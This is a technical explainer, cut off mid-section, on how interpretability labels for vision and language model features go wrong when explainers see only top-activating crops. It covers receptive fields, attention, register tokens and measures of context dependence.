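# Context loss when features are explained through top-activating crops

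## What does an explainer see when it is shown only the strongest crops?

Interpretability research studies what the internal parts of a neural network respond to. A common method is to find the inputs that make one part respond most strongly, crop them to where the response occurs, and name the part after what the crops have in common. A crop can be a square cut from an image, an image with everything else blacked out, or a short excerpt of text. This method allows an error called context loss when the response also depends on something outside the crop. The name then fits every crop shown but is still wrong, because the crops leave out a condition for the response.

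### Neurons, features and activation maps

The smallest part that researchers try to name is a neuron. It multiplies each output of the network's previous layer by a learned weight, adds up the products and, in a common design, replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. In a toy example from Feucht and Bau's *Neuron Interpretation* (2024), inputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 with weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 give an activation of about 0.67.

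In a convolutional network, a long-established design for images, the word "neuron" has a slightly broader meaning. A filter, which is a small set of weights, slides over the whole image and produces an activation at every position. Together these activations form an activation map, which can be shown as a picture that is brighter where the neuron fires more strongly.

Transformers, the newer design, first divide the input into tokens, which are pieces of text or square patches of an image. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues examine an image encoder that turns a picture of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 tokens in a 64 by 64 grid. Each layer holds a list of numbers for every token, so the values at any one place in the list, taken across all tokens, again form a map of the image.

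Many neurons are hard to name because they fire for several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition: the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that researchers train to undo the sharing. It takes the activations $z$ at one token and rewrites them as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. In the version that Ferrando and colleagues use,

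$$f(z) = \mathrm{TopK}(zW_{\mathrm{enc}} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{z} = f(z)W_{\mathrm{dec}} + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Here $f(z)$ has 8,192 entries, TopK sets all but the K largest to zero, and training pushes the reconstruction $\hat{z}$ towards the original $z$. Each entry of $f(z)$ is the activation of one SAE feature, and the matching row of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is that feature's direction in the network's activation space. The SAE runs on every token, so each SAE feature also has an activation map. "Feature" refers to both neurons and SAE features, since both produce a number at each position that researchers interpret as a response to something in the input.

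### From a dataset to a label

Much of the procedure goes back to *Network Dissection* (2017), in which Bau, Zhou and colleagues matched neurons against a ready-made list of visual concepts. Later work kept their way of cutting up images and replaced the list with an explainer, a person or a model that looks at the pieces and writes a short description, the label. For images the steps are these:

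1. Run the network over a large set of images and record the feature's activation map for each one.
2. Reduce each map to one score per image, typically the mean over all positions.
3. Rank the images by score and keep the top few. Ferrando and colleagues keep five.
4. Pick a threshold and mark the positions where the activation exceeds it. Bau and colleagues set theirs so that a neuron passes it at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. An SAE feature is zero at most positions, so there the threshold is often simply zero.
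5. Scale the marked region up to the size of the image, then cut it out or black out the rest.
6. Give the pieces to the explainer and ask what they share.

The inputs that get through the selection are exemplars. Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, define the exemplar set of feature $i$ as

$$E_i = \{x \in X : f_i(x) > \eta_i\},$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the feature's activation on input $x$ and $\eta_i$ is a threshold. The full set would be enormous, so in practice they keep the 15 images with the largest activations and set $\eta_i$ at the 99th percentile.

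For a convolutional neuron, $X$ contains all image patches the size of the neuron's receptive field, which is the area of the image that can influence it. An exemplar in the formula therefore still includes the surroundings of the spot where the neuron fires. These surroundings are removed at step 5, when the exemplar is prepared for display.

Instructions can also lead an explainer to leave out the surroundings. Hernandez and colleagues paid people to describe exemplars as training data for their automatic labelling system, MILAN, and asked them to summarize "everything shown inside the highlighted regions". A person who follows that request literally won't describe the surroundings, even when they are plainly visible.

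### Grass near animals

Hernandez and colleagues introduce their method with a neuron from a convolutional network that classifies scenes. It fires on patches of grass only when animals are nearby.

When this neuron goes through the six steps, the top-ranked images are pictures of animals on grass. Each activation map is bright on the grass, where the neuron fires, and dark on the animals. Thresholding and masking therefore keep the grass and remove the animals, so the explainer receives only green patches and writes "grass".

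The label describes each patch correctly, but it also predicts a strong activation on empty lawns, where the neuron is inactive. Collecting more exemplars does not help, since the next hundred crops would show grass as well. Cropping removes the animals that appear in all the full images, so an explainer who compares the crops can find only the grass they share.

This neuron is a context-dependent feature because its activation at a position changes when only the context (everything in the input outside the crop) changes. Hernandez and colleagues do not report that anyone mislabelled it. The example shows that the procedure allows this mistake, but how often explainers make it is an empirical question.

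### Why researchers still mask

Masked patches remain a normal way to present features. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes an influential pipeline by Zhang and colleagues for image-and-text models. It takes the five images with the highest average activation, blacks out every patch where the feature is inactive, and has a large vision-language model label the result. In *NeuronEye*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) also display their SAE features as top-activating patches with the other regions masked, and ask a multimodal model for a short label of what each feature's strongest regions share. They use these labels to sort the features into 64 groups, then switch on the groups that seem relevant to a question about an image. A feature labelled "grass" would be grouped with other vegetation even if it also needs something else in the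 image to fire.

In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) mask raw exemplars because, they argue, these carry noise from irrelevant surroundings. They keep only the image patches and text tokens with a positive activation, so that the label rests on those parts "rather than the global context of the sample". They widen each mask by one image patch or text token to help the explainer recognise the content. For the grass neuron, this would add a thin border but still hide an animal three patches away.

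Surroundings can mislead an explainer. Ferrando and colleagues found that explainers given top-activating images tend to name a striking foreground object when the feature tracks the background. One of their features seems to respond to dense, thin branches with small berries, but the label from its top images was "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms." They call this contextual bias. It is the reverse of context loss, because the explainer credits the feature with something that only happened to be in the picture. An explainer shown full images for the grass neuron might well write "cows". Masking guards against contextual bias, but it makes context loss more likely when a feature does depend on its surroundings.

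### Cropping before or after the network runs

In the procedure above, the network processes the whole image before it is cropped, so the animals contribute to the activation but the explainer doesn't see them. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of cropping for SAE features from an image generator. In each generated image, it finds the token where a feature is strongest and cuts a patch around it. It keeps the 64 strongest patches, embeds them with a model that places images and text in a shared space, and averages the embeddings, giving more weight to stronger activations. This average represents the feature when a user searches for a phrase such as "red dress". A feature that behaved like the grass neuron would end up near the word "grass", and nothing in the stored record would point to the animals unless the patches were wide enough to include them.

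Other methods crop the images first and then run the network on the crops. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) resizes each crop to the network's normal input size and computes activations for the crop alone. It arranges these activations in a matrix $A$ and approximates it as $A \approx UW^{\mathsf T}$, where $U$ and $W$ have no negative entries. $W$ holds a small number of concept directions, and $U$ gives the amount of each concept in each crop. A person interprets a concept by looking at the crops with the largest amounts. With this method, the explainer sees everything the network received. The grass neuron would not fire on a crop of bare grass. It could fire only if the crop also included an animal.

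Cropping first has its own drawback, because the concepts describe how the network behaves on enlarged fragments, but CRAFT then applies them to the whole images that people want explained. Fel and colleagues justify cropping by noting that modern networks are already trained on many crops. They are more critical of ACE, an earlier method that cut out irregular segments and filled the space around them with a fixed value, which can produce artifacts. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) follows CRAFT in fitting its concepts to 4, 9 or 16 overlapping crops per image, then using those concepts to encode the full images.

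One way to test for context dependence is to run a network on both the full image and the crop and compare the activations. *Object Context Leaves a Halo* (2026) does this for DINOv2, an image encoder, using 448-by-448-pixel images and 280-by-280 crops placed so that the shared patches have identical pixels. A difference in activations could come from the missing surroundings or from the tokens' positions, because cropping also moves each token to a new place in the grid, and a transformer's activations depend on position.

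### Other ways for a label to go wrong

In context loss, the missing evidence is in the same input as the crop, but outside the crop's edges. Several other labelling faults produce mistakes that look similar but have different causes, so a fix for one may not help with another.

Looking only at the highest activations is a sampling problem, because top exemplars show where a feature fires most strongly but not where it stops firing. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *From Activation to Intervention*. They gave a language model evidence about an SAE feature and asked which of two new, similar images would activate it more, where guessing scores 50%. For features of one encoder on bird photographs, top images with the active regions marked gave 66.3% accuracy, and adding images with low activation raised that to 73.0%. The gain was smaller on ImageNet, from 74.7% to 76.9%,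 where the categories are everyday objects that differ more coarsely. An explainer could have this problem even with a feature that depends on nothing outside the crop. The sampling and cropping problems do overlap in practice, though, since a low-activation image of an empty lawn, shown whole, would cast doubt on the explanation "grass".

A crop can also show several properties that could each explain why a feature activates. Gu and colleagues show two SAE features that activate on nearly the same images and regions, although one tracks whether a pattern is present and the other tracks how dense it is. The crops contain all the relevant evidence, but the explainer cannot tell which property each feature tracks, and showing it more of the image would not resolve this.

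Polysemantic features respond to several unrelated things. Hernandez and colleagues describe a neuron that fires on dog faces and on cupcakes. Its crops show both, so a careful explainer could list both, although MILAN's label left out the cupcakes. The grass neuron is different because it has a single meaning with two requirements, and its crops show only one of them.

On an activation map these last two cases can be hard to tell apart. Liao and colleagues present an SAE feature for a park bench that also fires on patches of grass. They read this as leftover polysemanticity, meaning that the bench feature also responds to an unrelated concept. But Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, point out that transformers mix information across the whole image, so the patch where a feature fires need not contain what made it fire. The grass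 patches might be active because there is a bench beside them, in which case the feature would have only one meaning. The map alone is not enough to tell which reading is right. When Liao and colleagues choose what to show the explainer, they favour exemplars whose activation fits within one visual region, and that filter could discard the images in which a dependence on context would be easiest to notice.

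## How can a feature depend on parts of the input where it does not fire?

An activation map puts each activation at one position, but the network calculates it from a wider part of the input. The size of that part depends on the type of network.

### Receptive fields in convolutional networks

In a convolutional network, a first-layer filter often covers 3 by 3 pixels. A 3-by-3 filter in the second layer combines nine first-layer outputs, which together cover 5 by 5 pixels, and the area keeps growing with depth. This area is the neuron's theoretical receptive field. *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution* (2025) gives its side length in pixels as

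$$s = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{L} (k_i - 1)\prod_{j=1}^{i-1} a_j,$$

where $k_i$ is the filter width in layer $i$ and $a_j$ is the stride of layer $j$, meaning how far its filter moves at each step. Three layers of 3-by-3 filters with a stride of one give a field 7 pixels wide. If the first layer has a stride of two, the field is 11 pixels wide.

Pixels outside a neuron's receptive field cannot affect it, so a crop of the whole field loses nothing, but a crop of the brightest part of the activation map can lose a lot. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014), neurons in the deepest layer measured have a 6-by-6 activation map. When the map is scaled up to the size of the picture, one bright position covers a thirty-sixth of it, while the theoretical receptive field for that position is 195 pixels wide and can cover most of it. The grass neuron is convolutional,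 so the animals that affect it must lie inside its receptive field, but they can lie well outside the crop.

### The effective receptive field

Some pixels in a neuron's receptive field affect it more than others. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) defines the effective receptive field as the region of pixels with a non-negligible impact on the neuron. The paper measures impact by the gradient $\partial y/\partial x_{i,j}$, the rate at which the activation $y$ changes with pixel $x_{i,j}$.

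Central pixels have more impact because more routes through the network connect them to the neuron. Take a one-dimensional network with filters of width two and every weight equal to one. After four layers, the five pixels in the field have 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 routes to the output. With more layers these counts approach a bell curve, whose standard deviation for filters of width $k$ and $n$ layers is

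$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}.$$

For 20 layers with filters of width three, this is about 3.7 pixels, while the theoretical field is 41 pixels wide. The theoretical field grows in proportion to depth, but the effective field grows only with the square root of depth.

The derivation assumes a simplified network, but trained networks show a similar gap. Luo and colleagues trained a network to segment street scenes, with a theoretical field 505 pixels wide. Its effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 after. Zhou and colleagues measured the gap without using gradients. They took the images that activated a neuron most, covered a different 11-by-11 patch in each of about 5,000 copies of every image, and recorded how the activation changed. In their scene classifier, neurons with theoretical fields of 195 pixels had effective fields of about 72 pixels on average,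 whereas first-layer neurons with theoretical fields of 19 pixels had effective fields of about 18.

These results make it less likely that distant context matters in a convolutional network, but a particular neuron could still depend on it. Zhou and colleagues centre their maps on the most active position and average them over images. If the cows stand to the left of the grass in some photographs and to the right in others, averaging spreads out their influence and makes it look weak. A small occluding patch may also leave enough of a cow visible for the neuron to keep firing.

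Gradients have a different weakness, since they describe the effect of tiny changes to the input, and removing a cow is a large change. They can also be too small to interpret. *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (2026) describes a model whose sensitivity seemed to be 99% local on one benchmark, but only because its gradient had almost vanished.

The reported size of a receptive field also depends on the cutoff. Luo and colleagues count pixels with more than about 4.6% of the central pixel's impact, while *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution* counts those above 1% of the maximum. If impact follows the same bell curve in both cases, the 1% cutoff gives a field about 22% wider.

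### Attention in vision transformers

A standard vision transformer has no such boundary, because its attention layers let every token take information from every other. Each token produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. In notation adapted from Lappe and Giese (2025), *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, the output of one attention head for token $i$ is

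$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\big(\langle q_i, k_j\rangle\big).$$

The head compares token $i$'s query with every key, and softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to one. The output is the weighted average of the values. If the query from a grass patch matches the key from a cow patch, the cow patch's value gets a large weight and some information about the cow enters the grass token. A feature calculated from that token can then fire on the grass because of the cow.

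Softmax attention never gives a weight of exactly zero, so the theoretical receptive field is the whole image after a single layer, and any crop could in principle remove something the feature depends on. Some designs limit attention, such as Swin, which computes it within windows of the image.

A trained model uses more of this reach in some layers than in others. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, reports that some heads in the lowest layers attend to most of the image, while others stay local. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021), Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues found the same mixture in low layers and only global heads in the highest ones. When they trained their larger models on less data, even the low layers did not learn to attend locally.

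Raghu and colleagues also measured effective receptive fields. These become much more global about midway through a vision transformer, but the central patch keeps a strong influence because the skip connection adds a token's previous contents to the output of each attention layer. A grass token therefore remains partly about grass. Their maps average over 32 images and all the neurons in a layer, so they show a general tendency but don't show whether a given feature needs its surroundings. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for individual features, including some that fire everywhere except on an object and stop when the object is removed.

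### Tokens with no image location

Most vision transformers also have a class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch. It takes part in attention like the other tokens, and its final contents serve as a summary of the image. A feature that fires on the class token has no corresponding image region to crop.

Image patches can also carry information about the rest of the image. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) studied tokens whose norm (the overall size of their list of numbers) was about ten times the usual. In a large DINOv2 model, these made up roughly 2% of tokens and appeared mainly on uniform background. A simple classifier could recover a token's own position 22.8% of the time from these tokens and 41.7% from ordinary ones. But a classifier given a single token could identify the type of aircraft in a photograph 79.1% of the time from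 high-norm tokens and 17.1% from ordinary ones. If an SAE feature picked up that information from a patch of sky, its crops would show sky, and an explainer would have no reason to mention aircraft.

A high-norm token can be at almost any position. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the high norms in one model to fewer than ten neurons. They copied each neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set its activation elsewhere to zero. The high-norm token moved to the chosen patch, and by choosing several patches they could arrange such tokens in a heart shape. They could also move it to an added token outside the image. In DINOv2, classifying ImageNet images from that added token gave 84.5% accuracy, the same as from the original high-norm patches, compared with 73.3% from a central patch.

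The class token seems to be one source of the global information. In *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) tracked the affected background patches through the layers of a DINOv2 model on 100 images. The patches first gave unusually high attention to the class token, up to 0.40 at layer 15, and their norms rose sharply a few layers later. When Ma and colleagues stopped all patches from attending to the class token, the average norm of the affected patches fell by 76%, from 523 to 124. That is still more than twice the norm of ordinary patches, so the class token is probably not the only cause. The patches could also still attend to each other, so a grass patch could still get information directly from patches showing a cow.

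The pattern does not hold for every transformer. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) reproduced it in the large DINOv2 model and also found it in some smaller models, although Darcet and colleagues had associated it with larger ones. In OpenCLIP-B, classifying images from high-norm tokens gave 69.5% accuracy, compared with 59.2% from ordinary tokens. In PVT, which reduces the image's resolution in stages, ordinary tokens gave higher accuracy (69.3%) than high-norm tokens (63.5%).

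Darcet and colleagues remedied this by training models with a few additional tokens, called registers, which store the global information instead. The high-norm patches then disappear and the activation maps become cleaner. However, registers do not remove the dependence on context, and they have no location in the image. Fel and colleagues trained an SAE with 32,000 features on a DINOv2 model with four registers and found hundreds of features that fire only on registers. These features respond to properties such as lighting and motion blur, which an explainer could recognise only from a full image.

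Information can also reach the class token through registers. Lappe and Giese let the last layer's class token attend only to patches or only to registers, and compared each result with the normal output. In the largest DINOv2 model, the register-only result was closer to the normal output. For one image, the part that came from patches had a cosine similarity of −0.009 with the full output, so the two were almost unrelated. The information had entered the registers in earlier layers, so a clean map of the class token's final attention would not show where it came from.

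A high norm alone does not show that a token stores global information. In the image generators that *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) examines, classifiers reached about 90% accuracy using some registers but only about 2% using the registers with the highest norms.

### Language models

Most language models that generate text use the same kind of attention with one restriction: a token can attend to itself and to earlier tokens, but not to later ones. The sum becomes

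$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}v_j.$$

In "She rowed back to the bank", a feature that fires on "bank" can depend on "rowed". It cannot depend on the next sentence, because the model calculates the activation without access to later tokens. This holds at every layer, since information never moves from a later token to an earlier one. A feature's activation late in a long document can depend on thousands of earlier tokens, while the first token has no earlier context.

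When an explainer reads a short excerpt, the missing evidence must therefore come before it. Text after the firing token may help the explainer identify the topic, but it did not affect the activation. Some language models, especially those built to classify text, allow attention in both directions, so the missing evidence could be on either side. Han and colleagues point out that language models mix context in much the same way as vision transformers, although their experiments cover only images.

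### A measure of context dependence

The definition of a context-dependent feature suggests a simple measure. Keep the crop exactly as it is, replace everything around it, and see how much of the activation remains. With $R$ different replacements, the context dependence is

$$C = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} f(x_r)}{f(x)},$$

where $f(x)$ is the activation in the original input and $f(x_r)$ is the activation at the same position with the $r$-th replacement. Suppose the grass neuron has an activation of 8 with animals nearby and 1 without them. Then $C = 1 - 1/8 = 0.875$, so 87.5% of the activation depends on the surroundings.

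A value of 0 means the average activation did not change, and a value of 1 means the feature stopped firing. The value is negative if the original surroundings suppressed the feature. The individual results also matter, because an average can hide large effects. For example, if a feature starts at 8 and two replacements change its activation to 0 and 16, then $C = 0$.

$C$ depends on the size of the crop. If the crop includes the animals, the grass neuron's value could fall to 0 even though the neuron is the same. In a TopK SAE, new surroundings can also strengthen other features at the same token and push the feature under study out of the K largest, which sets its activation to zero even if the evidence for it has barely weakened.

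*Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) proposes a different measure, the Contextual Dependency Score. It compares a feature's activation maps from two crops of an image, shifted by one patch, on the patches that both crops contain. Each map is scaled to add up to one, and the score measures how far activation would have to move to turn one map into the other. The score is high when the feature fires on different patches in the two crops. But if the grass neuron's activation fell from 8 to 1 at every grassy position, the two scaled maps would be identical and the score would be 0. Shifting the crop also changes each patch's position in the grid, whereas replacing the surroundings does not.

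### Why the choice of surroundings changes the result

There is no neutral way to replace the surroundings. The invented activations below show how much the choice of replacement could affect a grass neuron whose activation starts at 8.

| Replacement | Activation | $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 0 | 1.00 |
| Blurred original | 5 | 0.375 |
| Lawn without animals | 1 | 0.875 |
| Four random photographs, one with a horse | 1, 1, 1 and 7 | 0.69 |

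Replacing everything outside the crop with grey removes the animals, but it also removes the rest of the lawn, the horizon and the lighting. It leaves a hard edge around the crop and makes the picture unlike the training images. Any of these changes could cause a drop in activation. In a vision transformer, the grey also creates many uniform patches, and Darcet and colleagues found high-norm tokens on patches of this kind. The grey might therefore change where the model stores global information, although they did not test this.

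Blurring keeps colours and rough shapes, so a blurred cow may still activate the neuron. Different filters also remove different information. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel and colleagues used median blurring to suppress shadows, a smoothing filter that kept object outlines, and a high-pass filter that emphasised perspective lines. Features useful for judging depth fell into three groups that reacted differently to these changes. A feature that relies on shadows could therefore seem to depend on context under one filter but not under another.

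Natural surroundings keep the picture realistic but add new content. A random photograph may contain another animal, as in the table, or something that suppresses the neuron. An empty lawn tests more directly whether the neuron needs an animal, but only someone who already suspects that animals matter would choose it.

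## How often does the evidence for an image feature lie outside the crop?

An exact answer would require measuring the context dependence $C$ for each feature in a large random sample, using several natural replacements for the surroundings. The available counts use criteria that are easier to apply, but each measures something slightly different, so it makes no sense to average the percentages.

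### A hand count in CLIP

Han and colleagues made the most direct count, using CLIP ViT-L/14, a 24-layer image encoder trained to match pictures with their captions. They trained a separate SAE for each layer on 500 million image patches, then inspected the first 100 features of each SAE by hand. For every feature, they compared the patches where it fires most strongly with an attribution map, which estimates how much each patch contributed to the activation. They counted a feature as non-local if the patches that contributed most were elsewhere in the image.

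Very few features before layer 9 were non-local, and all of those fired only on the class token, which has no location in the image. The number rose sharply in later layers and peaked at layer 22, where about 14% of features were non-local. Attention would produce a rise like this, since each layer can move more information between tokens.

Han and colleagues' main example is a feature they named "Despair". Its strongest activation falls on a patch of background floor, but the attribution map highlights spilled pills far from that patch. They say the feature fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. A crop around the peak would show the floor but neither the pills nor the face. The grass neuron is a milder case because its crops at least show the grass. Han and colleagues don't report removing the face while keeping the pills, so the evidence that "Despair" depends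 on something beyond the floor is stronger than the evidence that it requires both the pills and the face.

The 14% figure is rough. Even if every judgement was correct, sampling error with 100 features gives a 95% range of about 9% to 22%. Layer 22 also had the highest count of all the layers, and the highest of many noisy counts tends to be a little too high. The first 100 features may not represent the rest either. Han and colleagues used a Matryoshka SAE, in which the first features usually have to reconstruct the activations without help from the later ones, and this tends to make them broader. Han and colleagues also call the hand labelling subjective, and they looked at only one model.

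A bigger problem is that the criterion may miss features whose evidence is only partly outside the crop. Another of their features responds to a roaring face and needs eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth. An attribution map for it would cover the face, including the mouth, so a reviewer could reasonably call the feature local, even though a tight crop of the mouth would leave out the eyes and nose. The grass neuron's attribution map would probably cover both the grass and the cows, so it could be called local too. The count therefore mostly captures features whose evidence is entirely outside the crop. The features it may miss are arguably more likely to mislead an explainer, because the crops of a non-local feature often look like a random assortment, which is itself a warning, whereas the grass neuron's crops all look consistent.

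*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, describes more of these features in the same type of encoder. One at layer 22 fires on patches with nothing obvious in common. Its attribution maps highlight three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third, so Kim and colleagues named it "Three". A single patch could not show most of these groups. A class-token feature named "Green Image" draws on green areas across the whole image. In the follow-up, "Despair" is feature 6,824, which suggests that it was not among the 100 features per layer in the hand count.

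### Scoring every feature in a dictionary

Ro and colleagues avoided hand labelling by computing their Contextual Dependency Score for every SAE feature in the final layer of three CLIP encoders. The score measures how far a feature's activation moves across the image when the crop shifts by one patch. They measured this on the five images that activated each feature most and divided the distance by the diagonal of the area the two crops share. In their highest-resolution encoder, where that area is 23 patches wide, one feature with a score of 0.32 moved by about 10 patches on average, and another with a score of 0.017 moved by about half a patch.

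Most features had low scores, but the histograms also had separate peaks at higher values. Ro and colleagues looked at each histogram and placed a cutoff between the main peak and the others.

| Encoder | Features | Cutoff | Features above cutoff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 24,576 | 0.14 | 7,247 | 29.5% |
| CLIP-L/14 | 32,768 | 0.20 | 4,881 | 14.9% |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | 32,768 | 0.13 | 10,445 | 31.9% |

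The 14.9% for CLIP-L/14 is probably close to the hand count's 14% only by coincidence. The two teams used different trained versions of the encoder, different layers and different SAEs, and they counted different things. The last row of the table is for the same encoder design with larger input images, and its share is twice as high. Ro and colleagues found histograms of a similar shape in DINOv2, SigLIP2 and DeiT3, so the split into two groups isn't unique to CLIP.

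The high-scoring features are closely linked to the high-norm tokens that store information about the whole image. In CLIP-L/14, their average activation was about 64 times higher on high-norm tokens than on other tokens. The positions of high-norm tokens also change easily. Shifting the crop by one patch moved the class token's attention to them by 4.4 patches on average, compared with 1.3 for other tokens. A crop of a high-scoring feature may therefore show whichever patch the encoder happened to use for storage in that image.

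High-scoring features are mostly inactive outside high-norm tokens, which are a small minority of patches, so their share of the dictionary differs from their share of the activity on a typical patch. Ro and colleagues tested the contribution of each group of features by subtracting it from the encoder's output and training a simple model on the remainder to mark out objects in a scene. For CLIP-L/14, the score was 26.7 with all features included, 26.4 without the high-scoring ones and 13.9 without the low-scoring ones. Anyone explaining how the encoder locates objects will therefore mostly deal with low-scoring features, which stay in place.

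Like the hand count, the score could miss the grass neuron, since it ignores a drop in activation that is equal everywhere.

### Features that fire everywhere except on the object

Fel and colleagues found features in DINOv2, which they call "Elsewhere" features, whose activation maps are almost the reverse of what a crop-based method assumes. One fires across the background of rabbit photographs but not on the rabbit, and it stops firing when the rabbit disappears. Its crops would show grass, snow or carpet, so an explainer who saw only the crops would have good reason to label the feature "background".

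Fel and colleagues found the Elsewhere features while studying what a simple classifier uses to recognise ImageNet categories. They estimated each feature's importance for a category by multiplying its average activation by its weight in the classifier. For several categories, an Elsewhere feature was among the three most important. One possible reason is that the classifier uses the average of all the patch tokens along with the class token, so evidence for "rabbit" counts as much on a patch of grass as on the rabbit. Fel and colleagues suggest that spreading the evidence out also helps when something partly hides the object.

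To check where the evidence comes from, they hid random parts of the image and recorded the activation each time, with 8,000 passes through the network for each map. The importance of position $i$ is the average activation over the masks that leave it visible:

$$\Gamma_i = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x \odot m) \mid m_i = 1\big],$$

where $m$ is a random mask and $x \odot m$ is the image with the masked parts removed. Suppose a feature has an activation of 6 whenever the rabbit is visible and 0 otherwise, and half of the masks leave the rabbit visible. The rabbit's position then scores 6, while a patch of distant grass scores about 3, because its visibility has no bearing on the rabbit's. In the real maps the animal was the most important region, although the feature fired around it.

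This is good evidence that such features exist, but it doesn't show how common they are. Fel and colleagues write that the pattern holds across a wide range of categories and illustrate it for rabbits, foxes and cats, but they don't count the features or the categories. Even if each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories had its own Elsewhere feature, these would make up about 3% of the 32,000 features in the dictionary. They could still matter disproportionately, because researchers explaining a classification tend to look at the most important features first.

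Near the output, where researchers often train their SAEs, widening the crop by a few patches looks unlikely to solve the problem of lost context. It would be enough if context mainly affected the patches right next to an object, but *Object Context Leaves a Halo* supports this only for the middle of the network. At the fifth of twelve blocks in a small DINOv2 model, background patches near an object changed more than distant ones when the crop around them changed. At the last block, the near patches changed 0.92 times as much as the distant ones, and in a larger model the ratio was 0.84. In the versions with registers, it stayed slightly above 1. Cropping also changes each token's position, so context doesn't account for all of these changes.

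### Features with no patch to crop

The register-only features in the same dictionary are easier to count. DINOv2 turns each image into 256 patch tokens, four register tokens and one class token. Fel and colleagues averaged each feature's activation at each of these positions over 1.4 million images and called the result the feature's footprint. They then calculated the footprint's entropy, which is low when the activation is concentrated on a few tokens and high when it is spread evenly. Most features had high entropy, but hundreds fired only on registers, and one fired only on the class token. That feature was active in every image, so it seems to mark the token itself and carry no information about the picture.

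"Hundreds" out of 32,000 features is at most about 3%. This count depends only on where each feature fires, so it is more certain than the interpretations of what the features respond to. Fel and colleagues base those interpretations, which also include lens distortion and artistic style, on selected examples.

A labelling procedure that searches only the image patches for strong activations never finds a register-only feature, so it produces no label for it. A missing label is probably less harmful than a misleading crop of a high-norm background patch, which is the risk in a model without registers. Registers may not remove that risk in every model. Ma and colleagues point out that work on DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, suggests that very large models need further measures.

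Researchers still use crops to label features even for high-norm tokens. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) trains SAEs to find out what these tokens store. For each feature, it takes the image crops that match the nine most strongly activated patch tokens and has a vision-language model describe them. If a high-norm token lies on a patch of sky, the model receives only the sky. The study also compares its features with text descriptions in CLIP's shared image-text space. This check doesn't depend on the crops, so it could reveal some of the errors they cause.

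A crop can also hide its position in the image. Three features in Fel and colleagues' dictionary fire in nearly every image and indicate whether a token is on the left, on the right or at the bottom. Others fire only within a narrow part of the frame. The cropped patches for a "left side" feature would appear unrelated, because cropping removes the evidence they share, which is their position. This isn't strictly context dependence, since replacing the surroundings wouldn't change the activation.

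### An earlier benchmark for prototype networks

Researchers met a version of this problem before they applied SAEs to vision transformers. A prototype network classifies an image by comparing its parts with stored examples. A bird might count as a certain species because its wing resembles a wing from the training set and its head resembles a stored head. The best-known design is ProtoPNet, from 2019. It passes the image through a convolutional network, which produces a grid of vectors, and compares each vector $z$ with each stored prototype $p$:

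$$\mathrm{sim}(p, z) = \log\frac{\lVert z - p\rVert + 1}{\lVert z - p\rVert + \eta},$$

where $\eta$ is a very small number. The similarity is high when the two vectors are close, and the highest value on the grid is the prototype's activation. To explain a decision, ProtoPNet enlarges the grid of similarities to the size of the image and draws a box around the top 5% of values. The user sees the box and takes it to be the part of the bird that matched, although each vector in the grid can depend on a much larger area.

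Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, called this mismatch spatial misalignment and defined it as

$$\Delta = \max_{\bar{x}} \big\lVert \mathrm{sim}(p, f(x)) - \mathrm{sim}(p, f(\bar{x})) \big\rVert.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the grid of vectors for the original image, and $\bar{x}$ can be any version of the image changed only outside the highlighted region. If $\Delta$ is zero, nothing outside that region affects the similarities.

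Nobody can try every possible change, so the benchmark searches for a damaging one. It takes the most active prototype in each test image and draws a box around the top 10% of its similarity values, a looser cutoff than ProtoPNet's. It then calculates how a small change to each pixel outside the box would affect the activation, and shifts all of those pixels slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this for 40 rounds, leaving the pixels inside the box unchanged, and then compares the edited image with the original.

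Two of the resulting scores matter most here. The activation change is the drop in the prototype's activation as a share of its original value. The location change compares the boxes before and after the edit:

$$1 - \frac{|b \cap \bar{b}|}{|b \cup \bar{b}|},$$

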